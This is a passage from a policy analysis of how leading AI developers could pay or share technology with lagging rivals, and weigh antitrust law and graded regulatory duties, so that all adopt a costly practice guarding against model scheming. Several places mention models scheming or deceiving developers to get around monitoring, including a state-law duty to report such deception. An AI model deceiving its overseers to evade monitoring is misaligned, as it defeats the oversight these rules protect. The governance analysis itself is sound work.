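C's minimum price is high because A and B have already committed. If the agreement couldn't start without C, signing would cost C only $39 million a year, and the lower risk would probably be worth more than that to C. A and B should therefore settle C's terms before they bind themselves. Otherwise, they would accept the agreement and C's minimum price only if they thought the risk without any agreement was above about 23%.

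C can also get a larger payment by becoming a bigger threat. If it raised its capability from 7 to 7.5 before the talks, it would need $22.7 billion a year instead of $16 billion. A laggard that expects a payment therefore has a reason to race until the day it signs. A and B could reduce this incentive by basing the payment on C's capability at a date before anyone mentioned payments.

Payments could also go from the laggards to the leader. If A adopted the practice alone, its rivals would gain exactly the $46 billion a year that A lost, so they could in principle pay A to slow down. But B would have to give up nearly everything it gained from A's restraint. B would also have the most capable model and would not be following the safety practice, so the risk might hardly fall.

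A government has more reason to pay the leader when a matched penalty shrinks the whole market. In the earlier version where customers can choose to buy nothing, about 70% of the developers' combined losses fall on A, the leader, so a public fund that covered those losses would give A most of its money.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose compensating a laggard with technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. In the paper's model, two states do research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

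Each discovery along the way is useful in itself. The leader gets the full benefit until the other state has the discovery too, and then the two split it. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. The winner of the race receives a benefit in every later period, while the loser suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing permanently.

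The laggard gets new technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. Whether both gain enough depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works at only one distance:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
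| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard close behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to give it up in exchange for the technology. A distant laggard would accept, but the leader won't share because it expects to win anyway. Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts at any gap, but the leader never shares because it doesn't fear a race enough.

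This middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a state that is far behind may drop out without any payment, and if they are worth a great deal, both states race however large the gap between them. We therefore can't use the model to work out how many months behind a real developer would have to be to fall in this range.

Paying a laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology would work. If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before the payments end. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never starts. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough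 to punish a leader that stops sharing. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also played a part in this. But the civilian technology may have helped some countries towards a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

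An AI leader could also end up strengthening the rival it wanted to restrain. Suppose A and B give C methods worth 2 units of capability, which exactly offset the penalty from the safety practice. C's capability stays at 7, and each developer keeps the market share it had when only A and B were members. If the risk still falls from 8% to 5%, all three gain without anyone paying money. But if the methods are worth 3 units, C matches A's capability. The combined share of A and B then falls from 78% to 57%, and the risk may not fall as planned.

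Sharing safety methods is less dangerous for the leader. If A found a way to halve C's penalty, C's price would drop from $16 billion to $10.8 billion, and C's best model would be no stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that all rivals have an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, much as the United States shared information about nuclear safeguards during the Cold War.

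At the other extreme, every developer could publish all its capability research immediately. Gan finds that nobody could then get ahead, so companies would slow to the pace they would choose together. In the main example, this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But a leader would have to give up its lead, and Gan points out that late publication, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the result.

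### Sharing the winner's profits

Developers could instead agree that whoever wins will pay the others. We can test this in Armstrong and colleagues' model with the earlier example, where the lead is 0.2, the winner's advantage is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4. If both teams promise that the winner will give the loser a sixth of the prize, a safe win is worth 0.83 and a safe loss 0.67.

If the leader chooses complete safety, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.67, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Promising money to the runner-up raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.83, because the leader no longer has to take risks to stay in front. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.67.

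Under the windfall clause studied by Bova and colleagues, the winner gives the money to good causes rather than to a rival. If developers value a donated dollar at 70 cents, the winner in the same example must donate 68% of the prize to make complete safety possible. This is much more than the payment to a rival, because the winner also values the donation, so each dollar narrows the gap between winning and losing by less. Both teams still gain, with payoffs of 0.80 and 0.64.

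Bova and colleagues' clause is a threshold agreement because it takes effect only if every competitor signs. They ask when two firms would pledge the entire prize before knowing which of them will lead. With capabilities up to 2 and a winner's advantage of 0.5, the firms gain from the pledge if they value a donated dollar at least 58% as much as a dollar they keep. When the winner's advantage is 1, the race is more dangerous, and the firms gain even if they value a donated dollar only 29% as much.

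A developer that knows it has a long lead may refuse to sign. If the lead is at least as large as the winner's advantage, the leader is completely safe without the clause and would get nothing in return for the money it gave away. Bova and colleagues find that firms that signed earlier would rarely want to leave, but the winner may prefer a smaller donation once it knows it is ahead. It might also be powerful enough by then to obstruct a court trying to enforce the promise.

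Gan's results give some support to making the prize smaller, although Gan doesn't model profit sharing. In Gan's main example, when the prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, racing companies cut research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

Developers could also divide the gains by giving a reluctant rival shares in their companies. In the reference's illustration, A and B could give C about 18% of their combined value on the condition that it joined, and could afford up to about 21%. If C kept the shares whether or not it joined, they would be far less persuasive, because C would consider only how much its joining raised their value. It would need to own about 85% of both companies for that increase to be enough. Google has invested in Anthropic, a competitor, but a minority stake like that probably does little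 to make Google accept a costly practice.

### Computing power and public subsidies

Computing power is a natural side payment when the safety practice uses chips. If C has to divert a tenth of its training compute to monitoring for scheming, an 11% increase in its supply would restore the amount it had for training. A government, a cloud company or A itself could provide the chips. But C might use them to improve capabilities instead, so giving them to an evaluator that runs the monitoring would be safer.

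Trailing Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek may be hard to bring in with side payments. Holland & Knight lists export controls among the legal risks of a pacing arrangement, and Amodei's plan would tighten those controls on Chinese developers instead of giving them chips.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which developer a government should help. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

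Making computing power cheaper for everyone can make a disaster more likely. In one example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Suppose doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster to a quarter. If a developer then doubles the computing power it uses for both, those odds fall by 29%. In this case, a government would improve the odds by raising the price of computing power.

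Subsidising one developer may help, but the right recipient depends on how strongly performance and safety conflict. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power, and let the government halve the price that one or both of them pay:

- **Little conflict:** helping the less productive developer can be better, since it narrows the gap and puts less pressure on the laggard to cut corners.
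- **Moderate conflict:** helping only the more productive developer is best, because it can afford to spend more on safety when its rival is further behind.
- **Severe conflict:** giving no subsidy is best.

A large enough subsidy to either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other can barely compete. A modest subsidy may only intensify the race, so policymakers can't assume that a small subsidy would help just because a large one would.

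Helping the more careful company isn't reliably better either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the government should help a developer that thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does. When their beliefs are closer, the subsidy may backfire by making the less worried rival cut more corners. Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically at many parameter values but didn't prove them in general.

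Their subsidy also has no safety condition. A government could instead pay only for verified safety work, which would be closer to a side payment, but the paper leaves that kind of contract to future research.

### What environmental treaties paid for

The simple climate model from earlier shows why a joint gain may not be enough. A fourth country that joins an agreement of three loses 1.5, while the original three gain 7.5 in total, so they could easily compensate it.

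But each original member would now do better by leaving, because it would gain 1.5 from leaving a group of four and save the 0.5 it had been paying the newcomer. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) that payments can enlarge an agreement like this if some countries commit to staying in it. A and B's binding agreement provides that commitment, although it also lets C charge more.

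Barrett, in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), found that side payments do little when countries are alike but can greatly increase participation when some have much more at stake than others. A leading developer that feared scheming and a trailing one that didn't would be closer to the unequal case.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer, used such payments. In 1990, its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. Donors had contributed more than $4 billion by the early 2020s. Developing countries ended nearly all production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the 2010 deadline.

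China and India had reasons besides the money to join the treaty. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and manufacturers had developed substitutes, so both countries stood to lose something by staying out.

The fund also tried to discourage countries from expanding a harmful industry in order to be paid for closing it. Its executive committee decided not to finance the conversion of any production capacity installed after 25 July 1995. AI developers could use a similar cut-off date to discourage a trailing developer from speeding up its work to get a larger payment.

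The size of the fund's payments would be harder to copy. The fund covers the extra cost of using a different chemical, not the profit a country might make by staying out while others comply. C's equivalent extra cost is the $39 million it loses under the agreement compared with having none, but it would need $16 billion to give up the advantage of holding out. An AI fund would be affordable only if C couldn't count on that advantage, for example because the agreement couldn't take effect without its signature or because customers refused to buy from developers outside it.

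### Keeping both sides to the bargain

C could take the $16 billion and secretly skip the practice, while keeping the market share it would have as a hold-out. Giving C stock in A and B wouldn't prevent this, because C would gain more from the extra sales than it lost on the stock. A and B would need to make each instalment conditional on C passing an inspection.

C would gain about $8.8 billion in sales if inspectors took six months to discover its cheating. A and B could discourage cheating by holding back the first half-year's payment of $8 billion, plus a little more. C would need protection against A and B inventing a violation to avoid paying, so an outside body would have to hold the money and judge compliance.

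A technology bargain can work despite some secrecy. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard whose research the leader can't observe. The laggard can't use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it. If the final breakthrough is far away or accidents are damaging, the laggard may do better by keeping its promise. They also consider a leader that hides its discoveries and shares technology on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but an honest leader could have a run of bad luck and nothing new to share, which the laggard might mistake for cheating.

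The gain from restraint can pay for inspections. In the reference's illustration, A, B and C have about $2.7 billion a year left after C receives its minimum price. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that the amount of monitoring they need rises over time. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster and its rival has less time to respond. Voluntary cooperation ends once the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

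### Antitrust limits

A competition authority could describe the cash deal in the illustration as A and B paying C $16 billion a year to give up $17.5 billion of sales. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their motive, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

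A promise to slow down could count as a restriction on output under antitrust law. Holland & Knight say a court would see it very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A payment makes it harder to argue that each company decided independently. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a case about patent settlements, the Supreme Court held that a drug company's large payment to a rival for delaying its product can violate antitrust law. It told courts to judge such payments under the rule of reason, so they aren't automatically illegal.

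Developers disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

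Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. A payment to C might help that one challenger, but it would do so by making C compete less.

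Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes more room for cooperation on safety itself. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns, and companies can ask the department to review a plan before they carry it out. In 2014, the department and the commission said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement is a useful precedent for sharing safety methods, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

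Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reported that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. As described there, the exemption does not cover payments or promises to slow down.

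Shared safety research is therefore the side payment most likely to be lawful, and cash for slower development is the least likely. The technology bargain falls between them, because sharing the technology may be lawful but C's promise to stop competing may not be. A public fund could avoid a private deal between rivals if the government collected the money and set the conditions. That would probably need legislation, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal AI laws.

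## Could different obligations for leaders and laggards work better?

Differentiated obligations vary with a developer's position, size or capability. They can compensate a reluctant developer without a transfer of money or technology, because a developer with lighter duties wins customers from rivals with heavier ones.

In the reference's illustration, suppose A and B accept the full penalty of 2 units, C accepts 1 and D accepts none.

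| Developer | Penalty | Share with no agreement | Share with unequal duties | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70.4% | 65.7% | −4.7 |
| B | 2 | 25.9% | 24.2% | −1.7 |
| C | 1 | 3.5% | 8.9% | +5.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.2% | 1.2% | +1.0 |

In the $100 billion market used earlier, A and B together give up $6.4 billion a year. C gains $5.4 billion of this and D gains the rest. If the agreement can't start without C, C should sign even if it thinks scheming poses no danger.

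A and B each lose 6.7% of their own sales. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without an agreement, they gain only if the agreement cuts it to about 3.6% or lower. When C accepted the full penalty too, cutting it to just under 9% was enough. C's half-strength practice may also reduce the risk less, so A and B should offer it only if C would refuse the full-strength one.

If A and B have already committed themselves, the lighter duty is not enough to persuade C to join. C would have 21% of the market outside the agreement and 8.9% inside it, so it would still need a payment. Suppose its half-strength practice cuts the risk from 8% to 6.5%, half the reduction assumed earlier. C would then need about $11 billion a year instead of $16 billion. That would leave the three developers only $1.3 billion to share, compared with $2.7 billion if C adopted the whole practice. The full duty with a larger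 payment is therefore the better deal here, if competition law allows it.

### Five ways to divide the duties

The table compares five designs in the reference's illustration.

| Design | Who would sign readily | Who might hold out | Rank | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for all | A | C, if the others would go ahead without it | Unchanged | Falls most if everyone joins |
| Duties above a threshold | Developers below it | Developers just above it | An exempt laggard can catch up or overtake | Exempt models stay as dangerous and win customers |
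| Grace period for laggards | C and D | A, if C could overtake it in time | Can change before the period ends | Falls later |
| Catch up but don't overtake | C | A and B | A keeps at least a share of first place | Depends on what C does once level |
| Common limit on the rate of progress | A | Laggards that expect to catch up | Unchanged | Falls if safety research keeps up |

As with D's signature earlier, an exemption matters more for safety if any developer can cause the catastrophe than if only the developer with the most capable system can.

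### A threshold just above a laggard

If the full duty applies to any developer with a capability above 7.5, A and B are covered and C, at 7, is exempt. C's share then rises from 3.5% to 21%, exactly as it would if C refused to join A and B, but C doesn't have to bargain for the gain.

The threshold also gives C a reason to stop improving. Its market share would fall from 30% just below 7.5 to less than 6% just above it, because it would have to accept the penalty. C would need to reach 9.5 before its weakened model was as good as the one it could sell at 7.5.

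B has a similar incentive to lower its capability. If it adopts the practice, its capability falls from 9 to 7 and it keeps 21% of the market. If it skips the practice and sells a model just below 7.5, it has 30%. B would rather give up 1.5 units of capability to avoid the rule than 2 units to follow it, and the rule would then bind only A.

A threshold does much less harm if it falls in a wide gap between developers. A threshold of 5.5 would cover A, B and C and exempt only D, which would reach 1.3% of the market. This would stop working once D caught up.

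A gradual scale would remove the sudden jump. Suppose each developer gives up half of its capability above 6. A then loses 2 units, B 1.5, C 0.5 and D nothing. Their order can't change, and no developer gains by staying small. But the gaps between them shrink, and A's share falls from 70% to 54%, so A would need to be much more worried about a catastrophe to accept this scale.

### Catching up without overtaking

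A grace period gives a laggard time before the full duty applies. Suppose C is exempt for a year and gains two units on all its rivals, as in the earlier example. By the end of the year, C is at 9 and A is at 8 after its penalty, so C leads with 66% of the market. When the duty begins, C drops to 7 and its share falls to 21%. C could easily promise to comply in a year, but keeping that promise would now mean losing 45 points of market share.

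A rule that lets C catch up but not overtake would stop it at 8, where it and A would each have 42%. A would still share first place but would lose 28 points. C would also have a model as capable as A's without having adopted the safety practice, so it would need to phase the practice in as it improved further. If C had to adopt the whole practice once it caught up, it would have the same reason to stop just short as it had under the threshold.

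This design resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the laggard races until it catches up and both firms then pace. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.15, the leader would accept this only if its lead were 11 months or less.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can sometimes do better by taking turns to develop than by pacing together. With the earlier parameter values and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, this is possible if the hazard is at least 0.1 and below 0.2. Each firm accepts a disadvantage during its rival's turn because its own turn will come. But these turns take the firms above the safety threshold, and the model includes only a disaster's effect on their profits. An arrangement that is better for the firms could therefore be worse for everyone else.

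A common limit on the rate of progress prevents overtaking by preserving the gaps between developers. Amodei compared his proposed speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent, the Los Angeles Times reported. He expected it to be harder to agree on than a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses or a requirement to test models before release.

A limit could also bind only the leaders. If it held them to 7 points a year on Epoch's index while laggards advanced at 14, Moonshot's July gap of 5.2 points would close in about nine months. Moonshot would have more reason to support this version, and Anthropic would have less.

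### What current laws ask of large and small developers

The EU and three American states already impose heavier duties on some developers than on others, based on computing power and revenue rather than on whether a developer is leading or trailing.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, in late November 2026 the law presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations had such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk.

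California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The same two tests appear in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

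| Law | Duties below the higher threshold | Extra duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and respect for copyright | Risk assessment, tests for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | A short report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments |
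| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar reports, with 72 hours to report an incident | California's extra duties, a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315, with the main duties from January 2028 | Similar reports, with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar duties, a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |

The EU duties in the table are from Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* gives New York's starting date. In the American laws, the lower tier covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

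In the three states, one duty directly relevant to scheming is the same for both tiers. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

These laws mostly require disclosure, assessment and audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent audits as the significant addition in Illinois. The three states require a large developer to follow its own framework but don't require any particular training method. A developer can therefore leave an anti-scheming practice out of its framework if adopting it would reduce capability.

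The fines are also small compared with the cost of such a practice. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after the amendment cut the maximum by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In the reference's illustration, A would lose $46 billion a year by adopting the practice alone. The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

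California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that such companies might later pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. The exemption was partly the result of bargaining. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, legislators addressed opposition by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

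### Two treaties with unequal terms

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each signatory's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty thus gave the leaders the largest allowances, the reverse of a graduated penalty that falls hardest on leaders.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. A laggard may therefore accept a lower rank if it gets something else it values. But in 1934, after failing to win equality, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A fixed ratio lasts only while the laggard expects racing to leave it worse off, and a trailing AI developer that hopes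 to catch up may not expect that for long.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries lighter duties. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. The limit prevented a country from using its grace period to become a major consumer. The AI equivalent would be an exemption that ended once a laggard came within some distance of the leader.

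The comparison is weaker on what a laggard gains from delay. A developing country that used the chemicals for ten more years was not close to taking over the world market, while C, in the reference's illustration, could lead the market within a year. The Protocol's members also supported the delay with money from the Multilateral Fund, so we can't attribute developing countries' compliance to the easier timetable alone.

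### Do unequal rules protect incumbents?

Critics argue that safety rules favour established developers because newcomers find them harder to afford. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes this case against the White House accord. It argues that the leading companies already have the internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight that the accord describes, while medium-sized rivals and developers of open-weight models would have to put these in place from scratch if the accord became law.

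The usual reply to critics is that the heaviest duties fall on the leader, but whether this answers them depends on the kind of cost. If an audit cost every developer in the reference's illustration $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of A's sales, 0.6% of C's and 11% of D's. A fixed cost like this does favour A, though it is only a small burden for C.

A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt D, which has sales of about $175 million, and remove most of the problem. The American laws use such a threshold for audits and safety frameworks. Regulators can also concentrate enforcement on the leading developers. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wants EU regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

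A capability penalty that is larger for developers further ahead has the opposite effect to a fixed bill. Under penalties of 2, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, A's share falls and both C and D gain, so it is hard to argue that this design entrenches the leader. That argument is stronger against the two designs that preserve the order of developers. A rule that forbids C from overtaking A protects A from its most dangerous challenger, whatever the rule's purpose, and a common speed limit has the same effect less explicitly.

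A threshold initially helps the laggard it exempts, but it can also protect the leader. C has a reason to stay just below 7.5, and staying there keeps it from challenging A at full strength. Regulators who want to avoid this should use a gradual scale or let a growing developer phase in its duties.

### Measuring who is ahead

Developers normally want to look as capable as possible, because high scores attract customers and investors. But unequal obligations give them a reason to look less capable to the regulator. In the reference's illustration, if B poses as a trailing developer and accepts a penalty of 1 instead of 2, its model is level with A's and its share rises from 24% to 46%.

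If the regulator relied on public capability tests, B would find this hard to hide, since it couldn't sell a leading model while claiming to be far behind. An unreleased model is easier to hide, because a developer could keep its best system in-house for research and submit a weaker one for testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's rules may cover a model its developer never releases, but regulators would first have to find out about it.

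Even honest scores are too imprecise for narrow tiers. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 spans 6.5 points, more than Moonshot's July gap. A regulator that put the two companies in different tiers could easily be wrong about how far apart they were.

Computing power is simpler to define, and a developer usually knows in advance how much it will use. But Digital Magazin points out that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, because an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than a wasteful one above it. At the sixfold yearly rate of software progress used earlier, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about 15 months later. A distant laggard could thus match the model that brought the leader under California's law and stay exempt itself.

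The same progress makes a fixed threshold a poor way to single out leaders. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well above the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that people expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but when the article appeared in April it had not committed to doing so, and the figure was unchanged in November.

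Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Distilled models are no longer mentioned in New York's amended definition and were never mentioned in California's.

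Revenue is the easiest of the three to audit, but it measures wealth rather than capability. Google and Meta would count as large because of their advertising sales even if their models were years behind. A company that gave away a frontier model as open weights might earn too little to qualify. The American laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales jumped from $100 million to $5 billion would keep the lighter duties until the following January.

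Regulators depend heavily on developers to report their own position. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider in the EU has two weeks to notify the authorities that a model has met the compute threshold, and it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The unit that would check such claims had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and training records, which would make it harder for developers to understate capability or compute.

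California plans to review its definitions every year from January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered and whether a developer can tell before training begins. A duty that applied only to the leading developer would fail the second test. In November, Anthropic's eight-point lead lasted eight days, so neither it nor OpenAI could have planned a training run around being the leader. Illinois avoids part of this problem by giving a newly large developer at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies.
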